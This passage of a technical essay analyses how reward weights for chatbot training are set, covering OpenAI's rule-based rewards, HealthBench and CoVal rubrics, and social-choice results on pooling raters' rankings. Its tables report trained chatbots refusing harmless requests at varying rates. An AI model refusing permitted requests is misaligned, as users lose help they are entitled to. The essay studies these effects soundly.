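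They explain this with the eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. Where the data vary little, a little noise changes the weights a lot. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. The first corresponds to the sum of the two weights and the second to their difference. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the variance of the estimated difference is about 200 times that of the sum. The fit therefore estimates the features' combined effect fairly precisely, but provides little information about how to divide that effect between them.

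Sharma and colleagues found that ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, suppresses the wild fluctuations. But the pattern of weights can change considerably with the strength of the penalty while the predictions stay almost the same. They conclude that the penalty that predicts best isn't necessarily the best for interpretation. This applies to OpenAI's fit, because the researchers chose the weight decay based on errors on the test requests. Several strengths might have given similarly low errors with different weights.

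Overlapping criteria also cause problems for stated weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that when every criterion has the same weight, a response gets repeated credit for a property that several criteria measure. An optimiser can avoid this by dividing the credit among those criteria, which makes the total more sensible but each weight harder to interpret.

### Features that no rule covers

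The rules place most propositions in a class. For a hard refusal, the ideal response requires an apology, and judgmental language makes a response unacceptable. One could therefore guess the sign of these weights, if not their size. But Mu and colleagues mark some propositions with a plus sign, which means that they belong to no class but still enter the fit as features. There is one for hard refusals (partial compliance) and none for soft refusals. For requests that the chatbot should answer, there are eight out of 13:

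- judgmental language
- encouragement to seek professional help
- gentle encouragement to seek help
- partial compliance
- a request for more information
- an apology
- an empathetic apology
- a statement of inability to comply

The optimiser, not a rule, determines whether these traits count for or against a response. The result depends on which synthetic responses have the traits and how the base model scores those responses. Sometimes it is easy to predict. For example, a refusal of a harmless request ranks below a helpful answer, so a statement of inability to comply will usually occur in the lower-ranked response, and a negative weight on it helps produce the right order.

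Apologies are a less clear case. Refusals usually contain one, so apologies could also get a negative weight, even though nobody decided that they are bad. A helpful answer that begins "Sorry for the confusion" would then lose some reward. If the data include enough good answers with apologies, the optimiser can put the penalty on the statement of inability instead. If the two always occur together, the optimiser can't separate their effects, and weight decay will divide the penalty between them.

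A chatbot's request for more information can be helpful, as when it asks which programming language a user wants, or unhelpful, as when it asks a string of unnecessary questions. The fit has to give both the same weight per unit of probability. That weight may be negative if the base model already rewards clarifying questions too much, or positive if it undervalues them, so the sign does not represent a policy about questions.

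Including these features is reasonable because they let the fit use evidence that the classes leave out, and a reward that includes them may rank responses more accurately. But the data determine the direction of more than half of the propositions for harmless requests, so the weights seem to do more than put numbers on written rules.

### Distances that no rule sets

The fit only has to get the order right, by a margin of at least one point. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the distances between rewards. For the training objective from the beginning, which balances reward against movement away from a reference model, the best possible language model is

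$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If one response scores $d$ points below another, training divides its odds against the other by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, that is a factor of about 7 for one point, 55 for two and 403 for three. In the worked example, the malware scored two points below the ideal refusal with the first base model and three points below it with the second. Both rewards satisfy the rules perfectly, but with the same reference model, the second would make malware about seven times rarer relative to the ideal refusal. Actual training only approximates this result, but the size of the gap still matters.

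Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained two medium-size chatbots with stated weights on the five classes, and the second set of weights was ten times the first. The rule-based part of the reward alone therefore ranks any set of responses the same way in both runs. The first chatbot replied in the ideal style to 2.9% of the requests that called for a hard refusal, and the second to 67.5%. Part of the difference may come from changes in the order of the total rewards, because larger weights override the base model more often. But even where the order stays the same, a reward gap ten times as wide pushes the chatbot much harder towards the better response.

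A developer who believes that malware is far worse than scolding could express this by requiring a larger margin between them. Someone would have to choose the size of that margin, so it would be a stated number.

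## How stated weights compare

A developer sets a stated weight directly, for example by writing that disallowed content counts four times as much as a scolding tone. A critic can ask why the developer chose that number, and the developer can change it without collecting rankings or running an optimiser. With a fitted weight, the critic can only question the rules or rankings behind it. But developers can only answer for a stated weight if they really chose it and understand what it does.

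### OpenAI's hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues stated weights for two of their chatbots. For the first, the five class weights were 1 for ideal, 1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 each for unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. For the second, they multiplied these weights by ten. The weights applied to every response type, and individual propositions had no weights of their own.

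| Weights | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Stated | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Stated, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

Two column headings in the paper's table of these results seem to be swapped, and the figures above assume that they are. As printed, the table shows that the chatbot trained on human safety data almost never refused a harmless request but often produced unsafe content, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The 16-point fall in needless refusals that Mu and colleagues report for that chatbot's base model also appears only in the column headed "Not-Unsafe". However, the figures for the two chatbots whose base model had learned from outdated safety data match the text as printed. A swap wouldn't affect F1, which treats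 both columns alike.

The F1 scores don't separate the three chatbots, because each has a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9 points. But the chatbot with the stated weights multiplied by ten refused six percentage points more of the harmless requests than the one with fitted weights, and its share of safe responses was four points higher. Both differences are about three times their standard error. The chatbot with the original stated weights differed from the fitted version in the same directions, but those differences could be chance. The chatbot with the larger weights was nearly as safe as the one trained on human safety data and answered 12 points more of the harmless requests, so a developer who weights safety more heavily than F1 does might prefer it to the fitted version.

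The scale of the weights mattered most for style, which F1 ignores. Take the earlier base model that scored an ideal refusal 0, a judgmental refusal 0.5 and a reply with malware 2. If the grader is certain of each reply's class, the total rewards are:

| Reply | Base model's score | Total with stated weights | Total with weights times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.17 | −2.83 |
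| Malware | 2 | 1 | −8 |

With the original weights, the malware response ties with the ideal refusal, because the two-point gap between their weights only cancels the base model's preference for the malware. Multiplying the weights by ten corrects the order but also overrides most of what the base model learned from raters, which may be why the second chatbot refused more harmless requests. Anyone who states weights for such a reward needs to know the scale of the base model's scores, which is unrelated to how harmful malware is.

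The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating the weights. The fitted rewards had 18 to 23 features and separate weights for each response type, while the stated version had only five weights. Those five are evenly spaced, so a refusal with flawed style scores as far below an ideal one as a response with malware scores below a scolding refusal. Probably no one at OpenAI thinks those gaps should be equal, so the weights look more like a convenient starting point than a considered judgment. The paper also lists a run called "FixedOpt", which had an F1 of 89.5 and refused more harmless requests than either of the other runs with stated weights. The name could mean that someone tuned the weights, but the paper doesn't explain it, so the run isn't evidence for or against stating them.

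### Points from physicians and from labels

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, has weights that experts chose. It contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote, according to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains the scoring. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score for conversation $i$ is

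$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\, w_{ij})}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8 points. A response that meets only the last two scores −3 out of 15, or −0.2. The final result is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

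A physician can defend each of these point values on medical grounds, but a criterion's influence on the average also depends on the other points in the rubric. Every conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has. A 10-point criterion is therefore half of the available score in a rubric with 20 positive points, but a sixth in a rubric with 60.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train a small language model. Larger models wrote several criteria for each question from a reference answer and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. These four numbers set the weights of about 155,000 criteria in the medical dataset alone.

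One question in that dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, omitting the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. With the researchers' weights, an answer that omits these risks loses 0.9 out of 5.3 points, or 17% of the reward. The language model had also given each criterion a numerical weight, which the researchers didn't use. It gave the essential criteria 5 points each and the pitfall −1, so the same answer would have lost about 5%. Apparently no physician chose between these two penalties, though either might be defensible.

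The labels made little difference to the trained model. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, it scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% when Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels but kept the criteria, and 34.9% when they kept only the essential criteria. They also had a judge model read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed weighted sum, which they say "can be brittle". But the judge combines the criteria without writing down any weights, so this method gives up the main advantage of stating them.

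The same method roughly tests whether people need to write the criteria. With the judge giving an overall rating, a model trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained on rubrics a language model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Expert knowledge seems to matter here, but it can come from either a reference answer or a physician's rubric.

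### Ratings from a crowd

A weight can also combine many people's stated opinions, as OpenAI tried in January 2026 with its *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses to contested requests, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, participants first ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating. After language models had filtered out unusable entries, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

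The full version of CoVal gives criterion $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \bar{r}_k\, n_k^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is its mean rating and $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable sum. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but with sharply diminishing returns:

| Ratings | Mean | Fourth root of the number of raters | Weight |
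|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Sixteen people give 5 on average | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Eight people give 8 and eight give −8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

One participant's strongest demand counts as much as a criterion that sixteen people moderately support. Without the fourth root, the single demand would count twice as much as the other criterion, and if the formula multiplied by the number of raters instead, it would count an eighth as much. In the last row, two groups hold strong opposing views, but the weight is the same as if nobody cared.

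This method aggregates preferences, as fitting weights to many people's rankings would. No participant chose the final weight, so nobody can take responsibility for it as a physician can for a HealthBench criterion. But OpenAI published the formula and the ratings, so anyone who objects to the fourth root can replace it and recompute the scores. Hitzig and colleagues encourage people to try other methods and note that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences.

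The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four criteria per request. Language models, with some human review, merged similar criteria and kept the non-conflicting ones with the highest average ratings. Each remaining criterion counts equally. The researchers acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. For example, in one request, a parent wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. The score doesn't reflect the views of any participants who disagreed.

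With so few criteria, though, a reader can easily check how much each one affects the result. On that request, GPT-5's chat version met two of the four criteria, and its thinking version, which reasons before it answers, met all four. The chat version missed the criteria for encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and for providing enough conversation starters and a short script. If a reader thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote unconditional love and deletes that criterion, the thinking version still leads three to two. The versions tie only if the reader also deletes the criterion about conversation starters and a script.

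To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the short one. A lower figure for individuals is expected, since a single score can't match everyone when people disagree.

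The 75% may somewhat overstate the agreement. Each person ranked three responses: the earlier favourite, a language model's rewrite designed to meet more of the CoVal criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general quality. People may have liked the criteria-based rewrite for its extra detail. On the original responses, the full and short versions matched the crowd on only 61% and 58% of pairs, even though participants had just ranked those responses when they rated the criteria. The researchers caution against comparing the two tests because the original responses had a wider range of scores. But they also found that people's choices are easier to predict when scores differ more, which suggests that agreement should have been higher on the original responses.

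CoVal contains ratings and rankings from the same people, so it might help show whether their stated weights match the ones their rankings imply. Hitzig and colleagues don't report this comparison in the main text or appendix. It would be impossible for a single request without further assumptions, because four responses provide at most three independent differences, which can't determine the weights of about 15 criteria. A researcher would have to pool similar criteria, such as those about neutrality, across many requests. Even then, participants ranked the responses before they rated the criteria, so some ratings may be justifications of a choice they had just made.

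### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have made this comparison in other fields. They ask a person to judge many cases, fit a regression to the judgments, and compare the fitted weights with the ones the person reports. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed several hundred studies of how people combine information. Studies often find that experts have only moderate insight into their own weights. A physician may sincerely give a criterion 8 points but weight it differently when choosing between two actual replies.

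*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* tested how well stated weights reproduce people's judgments. Regression weights did best, partly because they are fitted to those judgments. Stated weights did nearly as well for people whose stated policy was essentially a plain weighted sum, and their predictions correlated highly with those of the regression. This was far from true for people with configural policies, in which the importance of one factor depends on another.

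Configural judgment, in which the effect of one factor depends on others, may be common among experts. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors, and both showed a substantial amount of it. Judgments about chatbots are often configural too. For instance, an apology belongs in a refusal but usually adds nothing to a helpful answer. OpenAI's fitted rewards allow for this with separate weights for each response type and with class features, in which the effect of one proposition depends on the others. A plain list of criteria with one weight each can't do this, whether people state the weights or an optimiser fits them.

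Even someone with perfect insight into their own preferences might answer differently depending on how they are asked. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that ways of asking about preferences that should be equivalent produce systematically different responses. If CoVal's ratings conflicted with its rankings, that alone wouldn't show that the ratings were wrong, because people may not have one fixed set of weights that both methods measure.

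### When the exact weights matter

Inaccurate weights often do less harm than one might expect. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes presented evidence that weighted sums of several numerical predictors beat experts' intuition at predicting outcomes such as graduate students' grades, even when nobody had optimised the weights. Equal weights worked well too. In a passage quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), Daniel Kahneman concludes that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as accurately as the regression that was optimal in the original sample. One reason is that a regression also fits accidents of its sample, which don't recur in new cases.

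Two results about rubrics fit this pattern. Gunjal and colleagues removed their labels with no loss in performance. The short version of CoVal, which weights its criteria equally, predicted the crowd's rankings as well as the full version, and the two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. The ratings still influenced the short version because they determined which criteria it kept.

Equal weights need predictors that have some validity and comparable scales. Graders' probabilities don't necessarily meet the second condition, since their ranges differ. How much the weights matter also depends on how the criteria relate to one another. Suppose one developer weights two criteria equally, and another gives the first three times the weight of the second. If both criteria vary by the same amount and have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the developers' scores is

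$$\frac{4 + 4\rho}{\sqrt{(2 + 2\rho)(10 + 6\rho)}}$$

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |

When good responses tend to satisfy two criteria at once, tripling the weight of one hardly changes how responses are ranked. It matters much more when the criteria usually conflict, as when a more detailed answer to a borderline request is also more dangerous. Much of the disagreement about how chatbots should behave is about such conflicts.

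Reinforcement learning also makes weights matter more than they do in Dawes's examples. A chatbot learns to produce whatever responses score highest, whereas students don't change their test results to suit the formula that predicts their grades. If one criterion has too much weight, training can push the chatbot towards responses that satisfy it at the expense of the others, even if such responses were rare in the data on which the two sets of weights seemed to agree.

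## How judgments from many people become one weight

Several raters will disagree about some pairs of responses, but an optimiser that fits weights to their comparisons still returns one weight per feature. That weight depends on who made the comparisons, which responses they compared, and which loss function the developer chose.

### Two groups and one feature

Suppose two responses are identical except that one adds a warning, and the grader is certain which one has it. Group A prefers the response with the warning in 80% of such pairs, and group B in 10%. If 70% of the comparisons come from group A, the pooled share in favour of the warning is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces this share when the weight on warnings is ln(0.59/0.41), or +0.36. If each group supplies half of the comparisons, the share is 45% and the weight is −0.20. The weight is negative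 whenever group A supplies less than about 57% of the comparisons.

Each group's preferences were the same in both fits, and only the recruitment mix changed. The weight of +0.36 alone can't show a reader whether the data came from these two groups or from raters who each prefer the warning 59% of the time. Recruiting equal numbers of people from each group doesn't guarantee them equal influence on the weight, because that influence depends on how many comparisons each group supplies. Group A could make up half of the raters and still supply 70% of the data if its members each label a little over twice as many pairs as the other group's members.

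Reinforcement learning can turn this small change into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot adds a warning half the time before training, and the constant β, which penalises movement away from the starting model, is 0.1. After ideal training, the chatbot would add the warning 97% of the time if the weight were +0.36, but only 12% of the time if it were −0.20.

Pooling the comparisons is also not the same as averaging the groups' weights. Fitted separately, group A's weight would be +1.39 and group B's −2.20, since group B is more consistent in its dislike. The table compares three ways of getting one weight from the same data. The last column uses OpenAI's hinge loss, without weight decay and with equal scores from the base reward model:

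| Comparisons from group A | Pooled share for the warning | Pooled Bradley-Terry weight | Average of the groups' weights | Pooled hinge-loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59% | +0.36 | +0.31 | +1 |
| 60% | 52% | +0.08 | −0.05 | +1 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | −0.41 | −1 |

In the middle row, pooling and averaging give warnings weights of opposite sign. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging people's weights is the right method for a developer who wants to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. This requires the weights to measure how much each person gains, but Group B's −2.20 might mean that its members strongly dislike warnings, or only that they are very consistent about a mild dislike.

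The hinge loss hides disagreement more thoroughly than the Bradley-Terry loss. It is lowest at a weight of +1 whenever a majority of comparisons favours the warning, so a 52% majority and a 99% majority produce the same weight. A Bradley-Terry weight near zero at least suggests that the feature is either unimportant or contested.

### Raters as sets of weights

A pooled fit is guaranteed to follow the majority when there is one feature, but not when there are several. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this problem using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. In their model, called linear social choice, each response is a list of feature values. Each rater has a private set of weights for those features and ranks the responses by the weighted sum. The method for combining the raters takes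 only their rankings as input and must return one set of weights for the same features.

This model closely matches a rule-based reward fitted to people's rankings, because such a reward has features fixed in advance and outputs a weighted sum. The assumption that raters also judge by weighted sums is generous, since people's judgments are often configural, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the others. In the model, every rater also ranks every response, which doesn't happen in any real dataset. This strengthens the negative results, because the methods fail even with complete information.

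Ge and colleagues test methods against two requirements, or axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater ranks response $a$ above response $b$, the fitted reward must also score $a$ above $b$.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the fitted weights must produce that ranking.

The usual methods choose the weights $w$ that minimise a total loss over all raters and all pairs:

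$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_w(b) - r_w(a)\big)$$

Here $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of raters who rank $a$ above $b$, and $r_w$ is the weighted sum of a response's features. The theorem covers every loss $\ell$ that is convex, never decreases as the wrong response's lead grows, and is less than $\ell(0)$ for some lead. It also covers strictly convex losses that decrease in places. For each of these losses, the fit violates both axioms on some set of responses and raters.

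If $x$ is the wrong response's lead, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\ln(1+e^x)$ and OpenAI's hinge loss is $\max(0, 1+x)$. Both belong to this class. The hinge loss qualifies because it is convex, never decreases as $x$ grows, and is lower at −1 than at zero. Without the one-point margin it would be $\max(0, x)$, which the theorem excludes because setting every weight to zero would give a loss of zero.

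### How a fit can overrule everyone

The proof uses a pair of nearly identical responses. All raters agree on how to order this pair, but they disagree about the other pairs, where the responses differ much more. The optimiser sets the weights mainly to suit those larger differences, and these weights put the nearly identical pair in the wrong order.

An example with invented numbers shows this for the hinge loss. A user asks about a medicine, and a grader scores four replies on two propositions, "gives specific details" and "adds a warning". Nine in ten raters like details and care even more about warnings. The rest dislike details and don't care about warnings.

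| Reply | Details | Warning | Rank for 90% of raters | Rank for 10% of raters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1st | 4th | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2nd | 3rd | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4th | 2nd | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3rd | 1st | 0.15 |

Every rater ranks reply 4 above reply 3. The weights that minimise the hinge loss are 2.5 on details and 0 on warnings, so reply 3 scores higher than reply 4. This result violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because weights of 2.5 and 3.75 would reproduce the ranking that 90% of the raters gave.

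Replies 3 and 4 differ by only 0.04 on each proposition, so reply 4 scores higher only if warnings weigh more than details. A developer could raise the weight on warnings, but this would also widen the lead of replies 1 and 2 over replies 3 and 4. A tenth of the raters disagree with that lead, and their loss grows as it widens. Lowering the weight on details instead would shrink reply 1's lead over reply 2 to less than one point, which adds loss for the other 90%. Summed over the six pairs and averaged over raters, the loss is 2.32 with the fitted weights and at least 2.60 with any weights that don't put reply 3 ahead of reply 4.

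The fitted weight on warnings is zero even though most raters care about warnings more than anything else. In these four replies, detailed answers also tend to have warnings, and the optimiser reached the lowest loss by putting all the weight on details. The zero therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to warnings.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, although Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the error can be corrected without changing the result. They also provide some evidence on frequency, using a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a political or social question. The features were 768 numbers that a language model computes from the text, not propositions.

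After a pooled Bradley-Terry fit to a sample of 500 questions, the weighted sum reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of those on which only a majority agreed. Other weights for the same features reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%, so the features weren't the main cause of the reversals. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for the fit. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a method designed to reduce reversals directly could easily fit accidents of the sample.

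The two axioms also differ in how often they apply. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. Pareto optimality applies to many pairs with five raters but may apply to almost none with a thousand. Majorities exist at any size, so the 22.7% figure is more worrying for a large pool of raters.

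### Why OpenAI's fit avoids the problem

OpenAI's comparisons for each response type come from one written rule, which is like having a single rater. If the features can reproduce that rater's ranking, the optimiser can scale up the weights until every better response leads by at least one point. The hinge loss is then zero, and any weights with zero loss put every pair in the right order. The base reward model doesn't change this, because large enough weights override its scores. A single rule also avoids the problem in the medicine example, where a tenth of the raters disagreed with the rest and their loss grew as the weights did.

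Weight decay complicates this slightly. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with one rater and three responses in which a fit reverses one of the rater's own comparisons. This happens only because they fixed the overall size of the weights. When that size is limited, the optimiser favours the pairs that reduce the loss most and may get others wrong. OpenAI's weight decay is a mild version of such a limit, so some of the small error rates that Mu and colleagues measured on their test requests could come from it. But such an error is a mismatch with a written rule, which a developer can look up, and it doesn't exclude anyone's judgment.

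The theorem becomes relevant again if a developer ranks the responses separately under several principles and pools the rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. Two principles with unequal weights are enough for a violation, so one response could be more helpful and less toxic than another and still receive a lower reward. A single person who writes two conflicting principles can therefore create an aggregation problem. OpenAI's rules avoid this because they rank combinations of propositions, so whoever wrote the rules has already settled the conflicts.

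### Pooled neural reward models and the Borda count

OpenAI's method does pool people's judgments in its base reward model, which isn't limited to a weighted sum of a few features. A different result applies when a reward model can give each response any score. Ge and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with showing that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled judgments then ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the number of responses each rater places below it, added up over all raters.

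Suppose five raters rank three refusals. Three of them like brevity, and two want an explanation:

| Refusal | Rank for three raters | Rank for two raters | Borda points | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1st | 3rd | 6 | 1.24 |
| With a short reason | 2nd | 1st | 7 | 1.55 |
| With a long lecture | 3rd | 2nd | 2 | 0 |

The refusal with a short reason gets the highest score, although three of the five raters prefer the brief refusal. The Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality, but as this example shows, it can violate pairwise majority consistency. That may be a good outcome, because all five raters rank the refusal with a short reason first or second, while two rank the brief refusal last.

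The lecture affects the result even though it ranks last. If the developer removes it from the comparisons, the brief refusal leads by 0.41 points, because only the three-to-two majority remains. The developer's choice of responses to show raters can therefore affect which of the other responses wins. A developer can make this choice without intending to favour one group, for example by sampling responses from a chatbot that often lectures.

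Real reward models follow the Borda count only approximately, because each rater usually sees a small number of pairs and a network has to give similar scores to responses it represents in similar ways. The Borda result doesn't predict how a weighted sum of about 20 features will rank responses, because no choice of weights can produce most rankings of a large set. Ge and colleagues show that this restriction breaks Pareto optimality, which every standard voting method satisfies when it can return any ranking.

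### Attempts to restore the axioms

One remedy is to count only the majority's preference on each pair, so that the size of the minority no longer affects the loss. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency. They also prove that no method based only on majority preferences can satisfy Pareto optimality when its output must be a weighted sum. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, a majority-weighted Bradley-Terry loss that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025 satisfies both axioms when the reward function can take any form.

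Ge and colleagues instead propose a voting rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses that it beats by majority. The method goes through these steps:

1. It rules out every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
2. Among the responses that some set of weights could still rank first, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
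3. It fills second place in the same way, given the choice for first place, and continues down to the last response.

The result satisfies both axioms, and a computer can find it by solving a series of standard optimisation problems, at most about one for each pair of responses. In the medicine example, the method ranks the replies in the majority's order of 1, 2, 4, 3. But it requires the majority's preference on every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from scattered comparisons. It also returns only a ranking, and many sets of weights produce the same ranking. Since reinforcement learning depends on the distances between rewards, someone would still have to choose among those sets. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they didn't set out to outperform existing training methods.

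Hollender and Kraiczy looked for a remedy that keeps the ordinary fit. They first tried reward functions more flexible than a weighted sum. Pareto optimality still fails for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters. A developer therefore can't guarantee Pareto optimality by adding squares and products of the existing features.

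Changing the data works better. The difference between two responses is a list of numbers with a direction that shows how the features trade off and a length that shows how far apart the responses are. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, when at least two raters have different priorities, an ordinary fit of a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. Even coverage is not enough by itself, because they also found a violation with even directions and unequal lengths.

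Dividing each difference by its length before the fit makes all the lengths equal. In the medicine example, this alone makes the reward reproduce the majority's ranking, with reply 4 above reply 3. The weights become 1.0 on details and 2.4 on warnings. The drawback is that a difference of 0.04 between two of the grader's probabilities now counts as much as a difference of 0.80. With a real grader, a difference of 0.04 may be mostly noise, and Fan and colleagues found that rescaling features amplified their grader's errors in a similar way.

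Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If there are two groups of raters, the axiom requires the fit to adopt the larger group's weights entirely, so the output jumps from one group's weights to the other's when a few raters change sides. The hinge-loss weight on warnings jumped from +1 to −1 in the same way. In many applications, a compromise between the groups seems better. (Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with enforcing both axioms by reweighting, which doesn't match the current version of that paper.)

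Nasipuri and colleagues keep the weighted sum but add a separate correction to each response's score, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If the total is zero, some set of weights satisfies the axioms without corrections. A larger total may mean that no weighting of the features can reproduce what the raters agree on, or only that the method required too wide a gap between scores. The corrections are useless for training because a new response doesn't have one. The reversal rates of 0.4% and 1.7% therefore come from a variant that also penalises mistakes the weighted sum makes without the corrections.

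None of these methods helps when the majorities contradict one another. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer response 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. To reproduce these shares, each response would have to score ln 2, or 0.69 points, higher than the one it beats. No single set of scores can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero, and these would add up to 2.08.

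Adding features can reveal such cycles. A reward model that can't distinguish responses 1 and 3 gives them the same score, so the cycle doesn't show up. Adding a feature that separates them preserves more information, but more of the remaining loss then comes from disagreements that no score can fit. In experiments on three sets of human preferences, including ratings of jokes and of sushi, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features.

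That finding should be applied to fitted weights with care, because an optimiser can always give a new feature a weight of zero, so adding one can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the comparisons used for the fit. A developer won't resolve a disagreement between raters by splitting a proposition into finer ones, and may only find out where they disagree.

### Uneven ratings are not disagreement

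A weight near zero can also have a cause that has nothing to do with people's disagreements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, studied how to combine ratings on ten safety criteria, such as respect for privacy. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on each criterion from 0 to 1, and the pairs came with a record of which response people had preferred. For each criterion, the researchers computed the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

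$$H_k = -\sum_{s} p_k(s) \ln p_k(s)$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses that get rating $s$ on criterion $k$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The criteria with higher entropy were worse at picking out the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten criteria. The method, also called ENCORE, therefore gives them less weight:

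$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 2 by default. The formula uses only the ratings, so these weights are neither stated nor fitted to rankings. On the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, they ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained neural network. Much of the gain over equal weights comes from one of the five kinds of test, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

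To justify the formula, Li and colleagues offer a theorem which says that a criterion with maximum entropy gets almost no weight in a Bradley-Terry fit. The proof looks at how the optimiser changes a weight. Each comparison pushes the weight on criterion $k$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\text{lead})\big)\,\big(\phi_k(y^{+}) - \phi_k(y^{-})\big)$$

where the lead is the preferred response's current advantage in total reward. If the ratings on criterion $k$ are unrelated to which response people preferred, the difference in the second bracket is positive about as often as negative. The pushes cancel out over many comparisons, so a weight that starts at zero stays near zero.

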